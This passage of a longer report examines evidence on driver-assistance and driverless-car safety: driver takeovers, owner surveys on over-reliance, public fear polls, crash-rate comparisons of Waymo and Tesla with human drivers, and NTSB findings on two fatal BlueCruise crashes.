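Drivers also intervene successfully. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two-thirds involved the manufacturer's own system, and the rest involved openpilot, driver-assistance software that also recorded the data. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and red lights, which left 6,206 in which the driver continued along the lane.

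In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the automation switched off. This is partly because pressing the brake is a common way to turn the system off, but it also means that most of these drivers weren't waiting for the car to hand over control.

The danger often continued after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch rather than the five before. In the cases with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Wang and Zhou recommend that cars keep assessing the danger during this period.

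They also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the moments before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car let the vehicle ahead loom larger than a human driver probably would have. The drivers seem to have supervised sensibly in these cases, but a dataset of takeovers contains only the problems that someone acted on, and people who record their drives for such a project may be unusually interested in the technology.

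### Owners who treat the car as self-driving

In 2022 IIHS surveyed about 600 people who regularly used partial automation, around 200 for each of three systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving:

| System | Comfortable treating it as self-driving | Hands-free |
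|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 53% | Yes |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% | No |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% | No |

With 200 people per system, each figure could be off by five to seven points, so the low result for ProPILOT Assist is certainly real, but the gap between Cadillac and Tesla is less certain. Owners also said they were more likely to eat or text with the automation on, which fits how the heaviest users in the Volvo study behaved.

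However, comfort is an attitude, and the survey didn't observe anyone driving. Users' reports of lockouts are more closely linked to behaviour. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some had confused a temporary interruption with a lockout, so the true share is lower, but even that would suggest that the driver in Boston was not the only one to ignore the warnings.

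The same owners mostly approved of reminders and said they felt safer with them. Such approval may mean little in practice, as Mueller's Tesla drivers show, because people can appreciate a reminder and still learn to silence it with a nudge of the knee.

Selection affects the survey in two ways. People buy these systems, and choose a brand, partly because of how they hope to use them. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and most were men, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. IIHS also surveyed only regular users, which left out anyone who had tried the automation and given up on it. The field studies avoid part of this problem because researchers lent the cars out, though the participants still volunteered.

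### What Ford found before it launched BlueCruise

Ford studied these misunderstandings while developing BlueCruise, its hands-free system. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, which Ford later gave to NHTSA for an investigation of crashes involving the system.

In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise on a motorway in Michigan. One in four wrongly believed that if the steering failed and the car left its lane, the system would bring it back. Four in five missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, although they noticed later ones. Participants also worried that they and others would become lazy.

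Ford tested its own system in California in 2019. More than half of the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60% believed the car would return to its lane by itself. When Ford simulated an event that required a takeover, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

Ford told the newspaper that it had then improved the dashboard graphics and messages, and that nearly all subjects in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. Ford also said it had seen no sign of confusion in customer feedback or research since the 2021 launch. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and Ford says its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. GM replied that the 2018 results don't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

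Both replies have some merit, because companies run such tests to find problems they can fix. Confusion over a 2019 design is weak evidence about a design that companies have had years to refine. But drivers who understand a system after one drive may not supervise it well after a year. The drivers who hit the rubbish bag on Volvo's test track had been told what the car couldn't detect. Ford's claim about safety also depends on drivers paying attention, which is in doubt.

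### Names and advertising

IIHS thinks that names and marketing contributed to the differences between its three groups of owners. "Autopilot" suggests an aircraft that flies itself, whereas the "Assist" in "ProPILOT Assist" suggests help. In a 2023 poll by the motoring organisation AAA, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive a car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that California has had a law since 2022 that in effect stops Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving.

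A system's name alone can't explain the IIHS results. The name Super Cruise doesn't suggest self-driving, yet its owners were the most comfortable treating the system as self-driving. Its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the car does let drivers take their hands off the wheel. AAA's question covered several names at once, so it can't show whether one misleads more than another. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers would have to give two groups the same car, call its system by a different name in each group, and record where the drivers looked.

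How a system responds to its driver may matter as much as its name. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a later survey of 1,260 owners. Some of their systems stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering, while others stopped steering. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that users whose systems stayed on were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in certain situations. These figures again come from owners' own accounts, and the systems also differ in other ways.

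Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of more than 1,000 people who work in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology in ten countries. Two-thirds believed that advertising overstated what these systems can do. Thirty percent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, the most common answer. Brembo, an Italian brake maker, paid for the survey and may benefit from the finding that mechanical problems ranked lower. More importantly, the survey measures opinions, so it shows that over-reliance worries the industry but not how many crashes it causes.

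### Fear of driverless cars

While some owners trust partial automation too much, most Americans say they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. AAA has polled drivers about this since 2016:

| Poll | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | Just over 70% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
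| 2025 | 61% |

Fear was lower in 2025 than in 2016, with large swings in between, so there is no steady loss of trust. Small changes mean little. Gajanan (2017), in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, reports that AAA regarded the 78% as unchanged from the year before, when the figure was 75% (*75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, Automotive Fleet, 2016).

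The best-known swing in fear of self-driving cars came after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The next poll found fear up by ten points. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) links the rise to that crash and other incidents around the same time. This is plausible, but fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023, so swings of this size can happen without a single obvious cause. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that fear was still above 70% a year after the crash. In the simulator experiments, by contrast, trust recovered within one session. Fear may have lasted longer in the polls because people who only read about a crash have no good rides afterwards to offset it.

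In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. People who are already comfortable with the idea are more likely to try a ride, which must explain some of the gap. In a Cox Automotive survey, 83% of riders said their view had improved after riding, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). They may misremember their earlier views, but the ride probably reassured many of them.

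According to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, Cox also found that 18% of Americans had used a robotaxi. That is more than three times Pew's figure, but Pew's looks more credible, because even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used such a service (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). If Cox's sample included too many enthusiasts, its 83% figure may also be too high.

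Safety rules, as well as a ride in a driverless car, may ease people's fear of the technology. In a 2026 poll, 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The poll's sponsor campaigns for such requirements.

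### Switching useful systems off

Whether distrust leads to deaths depends on which system drivers leave off. Reagan and colleagues note that crash-prevention features such as automatic emergency braking have repeatedly lowered crash rates, and that keeping drivers from turning them off is a current concern. Partial automation is mainly a convenience. IIHS reported in 2020 that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown that lane centring adds a safety benefit like that of adaptive cruise control. On that evidence, an owner gives up a lot of protection by disabling emergency braking but little by never using Pilot Assist.

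False braking, in which a car brakes hard for a shadow or an empty road, gives drivers an obvious reason to turn off automatic braking. Suppose a braking system prevents 40% of rear-end crashes and nobody turns it off. Engineers then make it sensitive enough to prevent 50%, but it brakes falsely so often that a quarter of owners turn it off. Across all cars, it now prevents only 37.5%. The more sensitive version prevents more crashes only if fewer than one in five owners turn it off. These numbers are illustrative, but the share of owners who actually turn the system off matters more than how annoyed they say they are.

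Newsio (2022) reports that most drivers in the IIHS owner survey had needed to intervene because their partial automation system did something unexpected, and that Autopilot users were especially likely to say so. All of the drivers surveyed were still regular users, so these incidents evidently don't make everyone stop using the system, but the survey could not show how many others had stopped.

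Use of Pilot Assist did fall in the Volvo study, from about 28% of recorded driving time in the first fortnight to 16% in the second. The researchers' cameras recorded when drivers switched the system off but not their reasons. The drop could be disuse after disappointing experiences, but the novelty may have worn off, or the trips may have been different.

Fear of self-driving cars doesn't seem to turn people against simpler safety features. In AAA's 2025 poll, 61% were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, yet 64% wanted automatic emergency braking in their next car, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). People may still switch the feature off after it brakes for no reason.

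Nervous passengers who refuse a driverless taxi for a trip take on some extra risk only if the taxi is safer than the alternative, which for many people is driving themselves.

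## Crash records compared with human driving

Crash records can show whether a driverless taxi is safer than driving oneself, but only if they count the same kinds of events for both. Until 2025, driverless-car companies had to report minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report. Records for partially automated cars are even harder to interpret, because a person was supervising and could switch the system off when the road got difficult.

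### Waymo's first 50 million miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, is the best independent comparison so far. It counts police-reportable crashes, meaning those a reasonable person would have reported to the police, involving Waymo cars with no human driver from 2021 to 2024. It compares these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be between 60% and 75%.

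| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result is based on too few crashes to tell us much. With two crashes in 555,000 miles, the true rate could be from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, and one fewer crash would have changed the result from 3% higher than the human rate to 48% lower. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports a rate of injury crashes there 84% below the human rate.

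The pooled figure doesn't overstate Waymo's advantage, even though more than half of the company's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often. At the human crash rate for each area, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Waymo supplied the mileage figures, the only part of the study that IIHS could not check. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold for its true crash rate to match that of human drivers.

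### What counts as a crash

The crash reports come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes that happen with automation engaged or within 30 seconds of its use. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 in damage, and many don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, partly because drivers want to keep their insurance premiums down.

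The federal files for all companies held 1,692 records but only 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and two firms sometimes report the same crash. Teoh and colleagues removed incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving and events that weren't crashes, which left 736 with usable descriptions. They read these and judged 159 of them, or 22%, to be reportable or possibly reportable.

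Everything depends on that judgement:

| Waymo's driverless crashes that count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because the human rate leaves out minor scrapes. The choice between the other two rows is a matter of opinion, and Teoh and colleagues chose the one less favourable to Waymo.

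They also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, such as an officer's investigation. These appeared in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high, but that is doubtful because the last group is so large. Sixteen percent of its 577 crashes is about 92, and adding the other groups gives some 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 involved police, which is 1.7 per million miles, or 59% below the rate for human drivers. That probably understates Waymo's advantage, because police may be more likely to come when a driverless car is blocking a lane. It still gives an idea of how much the subjective judgements affect the size of the advantage, which remains under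 either measure.

A more objective rule, such as counting only crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, would be worse. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 federal reports in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain the imbalance, because the automated vehicle is usually the one standing still when hit. Fleets send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, for instance because a knock has misaligned a sensor. With all tows included, reversing crashes seem to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers, but no serious reversing crashes remain if only tows of the other vehicle count.

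### Empty cars and busier streets

In the IIHS study, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, a bigger difference than for crashes in general. Some of the difference arises because many of the Waymo cars were empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 had nobody in them. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board.

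If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the occupied cars' did, Waymo's injury rate would have been roughly 40% higher, but still about 74% below the human rate. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. This effect changes the severity of crashes but not their number, so it doesn't alter the 68% figure. Having no passenger to injure is also a real benefit, as long as empty trips don't add much traffic.

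The human baseline matters more, and San Francisco shows why. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, but the IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's baseline adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and also adds 32% of injury crashes as unreported. Putting the two baselines side by side separates these adjustments:

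| Area | IIHS human injury crashes per million miles | With unreported crashes added | Waymo's human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly the whole difference between the baselines. In San Francisco it explains little, and most of the rest is probably due to the choice of streets. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but its rate would be 64% lower than the IIHS baseline with unreported crashes added. Waymo's choice of streets is right in principle, since downtown San Francisco is harder to drive in than its suburbs, but a company that builds its own baseline can to some extent choose one that makes its results look better. Because the results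 depend on which streets the baseline covers, the 35% in the IIHS study is probably too low, and Waymo's 90% deserves some caution.

The federal mileage estimates for human drivers are also imperfect. The estimate for Phoenix fell by almost a fifth in 2024 while the number of crashes barely changed, which raised the human crash rate from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. San Francisco's estimate jumped that year, and its crash rate fell. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that these shifts made no substantive difference to their conclusions.

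The comparison excludes freeway crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, because driverless Waymos didn't use freeways at the time. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways, and the study doesn't show how Waymo would perform there.

### Waymo's own studies and insurance claims

Waymo's staff have published similar comparisons, with more miles and different methods, though the company has an obvious interest in the results. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's crash rate was furthest below the human benchmark for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

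Waymo has since extended the method to 271.3 million miles. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out at about 3 instead of 58. The injury crashes break down very unevenly:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
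| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. But according to IIHS figures, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. With only 13 such crashes, the difference could be chance, but nothing suggests that Waymos are struck more often, as would be expected if they braked abruptly and people ran into them. Rear-end crashes have fallen less than other types, which is unsurprising because a car can do much less about the driver behind it than about its own turns.

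The cyclist row also counters the IIHS study's result for cyclists, the only group for which Waymo's crash rate was higher. That 19% difference was based on three crashes.

Waymo publishes the identification number of every federal report it uses, so outsiders can check which crashes it counted. The human baseline is much harder to check. The best reason to trust the general result is that IIHS also found a large reduction, using a cruder baseline and its own reading of the reports.

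Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. An earlier paper by Jang summarises a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. There were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in them could be as low as about 70%. The study is also less independent than it may look, since it shares three authors with the Kusano paper. Liability claims also partly reflect who was at fault. If a drunk driver hits a stopped Waymo, the crash counts against Waymo in the IIHS study but probably not in the claims data.

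Critics cited by Infobae object that Waymo's new cars are compared with an average that includes many old ones, so the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. The claims study by Di Lillo and colleagues addresses this objection with a second comparison, which includes only the latest generation of human-driven cars. The reductions were 86% and 90%, almost as large as before, so modern safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

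Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, reckless or on the phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that a car can crash less than the average human and still not be "safe". The average is the right comparison for predicting how many people will be hurt when automated taxis replace ordinary driving. But a sober, careful driver who takes a Waymo instead of driving gains less than the average suggests, and these studies don't show how much less.

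### Which crashes become rarer

Jang's November 2026 study compared the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. Jang used a language model to sort federal crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Two types were clearly underrepresented among automated-vehicle crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share among human crashes, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%.

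These figures are shares of crashes, not rates, so on their own they don't rule out automated cars crashing more often in every category. Combined with the IIHS result, they can be used to estimate rates. If Waymo's total crash rate is 68% lower, a type of crash with half the usual share has a rate 84% lower (0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16). This is consistent with the 85% reduction IIHS found for single-vehicle crashes.

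Jang found that, in rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

The language model identified the type of crash correctly in 74% of the cases that Jang could check. Nobody can check the turning crashes directly, because the federal data record where the vehicles touched but not which way they were heading. The finding on single-vehicle crashes is more reliable because the model's errors made those crashes look more common than they were. Of 26 crashes where the contact points showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the wording of the descriptions, which the companies write. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result.

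### Driverless cars from other companies

Most of this evidence concerns Waymo, even where it seems to cover the whole industry. Waymo lists the operator type as "none" when it reports driverless crashes, but Cruise listed a remote operator. Selecting only "none" therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared human ride-hailing drivers with the early driverless operations in San Francisco of Waymo and Cruise, the two companies that had put many driverless cars on the road. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise had significantly more. The samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and they included minor crashes. But both companies reported crashes under the same rules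 in the same city, so different reporting duties can't explain the gap. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023.

Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for companies that don't publish their mileage. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but can't tell whether that is a lot for the distance its cars drove.

Tesla's robotaxis are an intermediate case, because the company has released some mileage for them. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by mid-January 2026. It compared this with a national average of one crash per 500,000 miles and concluded that the robotaxis crash about eight times as often as people. This comparison has the same fault as the first row of the table of Waymo's crashes, since the 14 include crashes that a person might never report. If only 22% were police-reportable, as in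 the IIHS sample, the robotaxis had about three such crashes, while human drivers in Austin would have had 2.8 over the same distance.

The 22% may be too low for Tesla, however, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just as the service started, which excluded many of the most trivial incidents. A comparison with Waymo's federal reports is more informative. Tesla's 14 crashes come to 17.5 per million miles, against Waymo's 7.4 under the older and broader rule. The true gap may be smaller, because IIHS had already cleaned Waymo's reports and nobody had cleaned Tesla's, but Tesla's rate still seems very unlikely to be lower than Waymo's. Many of Tesla's cars also carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, according to Reuters (2026), and others had people watching remotely. Without this supervision, Tesla's crash rate might well be higher.

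### Partial automation and emergency braking

The evidence of a benefit is much weaker for partial automation. The main difficulty is that cars with partial automation nearly always have automatic emergency braking too, which works whether or not the car is steering itself. Suppose that cars with neither feature have 10 rear-end crashes per million miles, cars with only emergency braking have 5, and cars with both also have 5. Comparing the first group with the last would suggest that partial automation halves these crashes, but the correct comparison, between the last two groups, shows that it has no effect.

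In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked for such an extra benefit in insurance claims and crash records for Nissan and BMW models. They found little evidence of one, which was consistent with what IIHS had said about lane centring in 2020.

The systems may still affect crash risk. The drivers in the Boston study used Pilot Assist for 16% to 28% of their driving time. If the system had halved their crash risk while it was on, their total risk would have fallen by only 8% to 14%, or less if they used it mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. A benefit or harm of that size is hard to detect in insurance claims. The car could also correct some of the driver's lapses while the driver has more of them, so that the two effects cancel out.

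Until there is better evidence, a carmaker that cites the low crash rate of its models with partial automation is probably citing the brakes.

### Tesla's mileage comparisons

Tesla makes much stronger claims. Its finance chief said in July 2025 that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer, and the company later claimed on its website that such cars travel seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Reuters examined the method and had 11 traffic-safety researchers review it. Ten called the result misleading marketing. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

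The worst problem is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which are often much milder. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the original calculation using airbag crashes on both sides, the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from its figures but kept the mismatched crash definitions. Dividing its claimed sevenfold advantage by the same factor gives an advantage of a little over twofold.

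Road type could account for much of the remaining difference. Tesla's own data show that drivers use Full Self-Driving mostly on highways, where everyone crashes less. If human drivers had 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 on other roads, and split their miles equally between the two, they would average 2.5. A system that was equally safe on each type of road, but drove 90% of its miles on highways, would average 1.3 and appear to roughly halve the risk.

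Car age also affects the comparison, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Reuters that any new car is "dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car", though he may be overstating the difference. In the insurance study of Waymo, changing the baseline from all cars to the latest generation moved the reductions by only two percentage points, which implies that the newest human-driven cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer liability claims than the average. Airbag crashes may behave differently, but this evidence suggests that car age is a smaller problem than road type. Reducing Benedetti's threefold advantage by a fifth for car age and then by half for road type would leave a ratio of about 1.2. The halving comes from invented numbers, so this ratio is not an estimate of the system's real effect, but it shows that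 ordinary differences in cars and roads could easily account for the advantage.

Driver age could also distort the comparison, because teenagers and very old people crash more per mile than middle-aged people and probably drive fewer new Teslas. The driver's choice of when to use the system could distort it as well. People tend to turn driver assistance off when traffic gets complicated, and any crash that follows counts as human driving.

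Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that repeats several of these objections and adds one about missing data. Tesla relies on its cars to report their own crashes, so it may never learn of a crash that destroys the car's communications, and the worst crashes would then be the most likely to be missing from its data. The letter also criticises Tesla for counting a crash only if the system was on within the last five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. This difference probably matters less than the missing data. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, the danger after a takeover with braking peaked about a second after the automation switched off, so most crashes caused by a late takeover should happen within five seconds. A 30-second window would also include crashes caused by the driver alone.

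None of this shows that Full Self-Driving makes driving more dangerous. Tesla could settle much of the argument by comparing the same cars on the same kinds of road with the system on and off, and sharing the data with outsiders, but it keeps its crash data secret. According to the senators, it is the only company that regularly withholds crash details from the public version of the federal reports.

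In November 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, showed shareholders a chart of a claimed 85% reduction in crashes and said the company was almost comfortable letting people text while the car drove. Even if the chart is right, it doesn't show that texting would be safe, because the drivers behind those figures were supposed to be watching the road. Tesla still required drivers to do so six months later. People who see a low crash rate recorded with supervision may stop supervising, and that rate would then no longer apply to their driving.

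### Low averages and rare failures

According to Infobae, Koopman's criticism of Waymo is that safety dashboards built on averages can work as public relations and play down unusual failures. The arithmetic partly supports him. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human baseline. If a new fault caused five extra injury crashes in a year in which the fleet drove 200 million miles, the rate would rise to 0.695, and the advantage over human drivers would fall from 82.2% to 81.6%. Someone looking at the dashboard would probably not notice the change, even though five people might have been hurt in the same avoidable way.

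A fault can also be very dangerous where it occurs and still barely change the overall crash rate. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes a certain kind of roadworks, and that the car has an injury crash on one in every 1,000 of those miles. That rate is about 265 times the human average, but it adds only 0.01 injury crashes per million miles overall, or about two a year for a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year.

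Crash counts and individual crashes can also make automated driving look more dangerous than the evidence shows. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in federal reports over six months. At about 50 million miles a quarter, that is roughly 8 crashes per million miles, close to the 7.4 that IIHS's data give for 2021 to 2024. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. A single crash like this can reveal a fault that needs fixing, but it can't show that Waymos hit children more often than human drivers do.

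Crash rates exclude some failures because federal reports leave out events without a collision, such as near misses, cars passing a stopped school bus and robotaxis blocking an ambulance. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect these events, along with every company's mileage. NHTSA describes its reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. Mileage would do little to provide that warning, but near misses would help a great deal because they can reveal a fault, such as repeatedly passing stopped school buses, before anyone is hurt.

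## Investigations of crashes with a supervising driver

Crash rates average over many drives, so they can't show why a particular driver and car both failed to stop. Investigators can sometimes work this out from the car's records. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes. It is independent of the regulator, doesn't assign blame and can only recommend changes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary cars at motorway speed, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system.

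### Two crashes in eight days

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was going home to Houston from San Antonio. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Its centre screen was showing him the way to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, with little traffic. The Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, and another driver ahead of the Ford had already changed lanes to avoid it. The NTSB couldn't establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit.

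Eight days later, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had parked behind it to help. Another car swerved around them, went out of control and hit the barriers. The Ford then ran into the Elantra. The Prius driver was standing in the road and the Elantra driver was getting out of his car, and both died.

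| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Last recorded alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before | 26 seconds before |
| Gaze in the last 5 seconds, according to the car | Mostly on the centre screen | On the road throughout |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |

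### A fifth of a second

BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car issues an alert. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts escalate and the car eventually slows down. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds could spend 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert.

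In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (One passage in the NTSB report gives 0.4 seconds as the maximum total, but the three glances at the road add up to one second.) The system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car devices.

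Such short glances are a poor way to spot a stopped car on a quiet road. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people saw brief clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

The driver had also received two alerts for longer glances, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert he was about 267 metres from the Honda. Braking at 6 m/s² from his speed takes 93 metres, so he had room to stop even if he had taken five seconds to notice the Honda. He evidently looked up long enough to clear the alert, but he was looking at the screen again within about three seconds.

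The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems to be a miscalculation, because most of the glance that set off the first alert came before those 30 seconds. The recorded glances add up to 10 to 13 seconds within that period, though he may have looked away at other times.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. A car has to warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, and also after a total of ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the total. A driver who looked away for the same share of the time as the San Antonio driver did in the last five seconds before the crash would reach the ten-second total in 12.5 seconds. It is unclear whether the rule would have produced another warning before this crash, because nobody knows how long he looked at the road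 after each alert.

### A phone in line with the road

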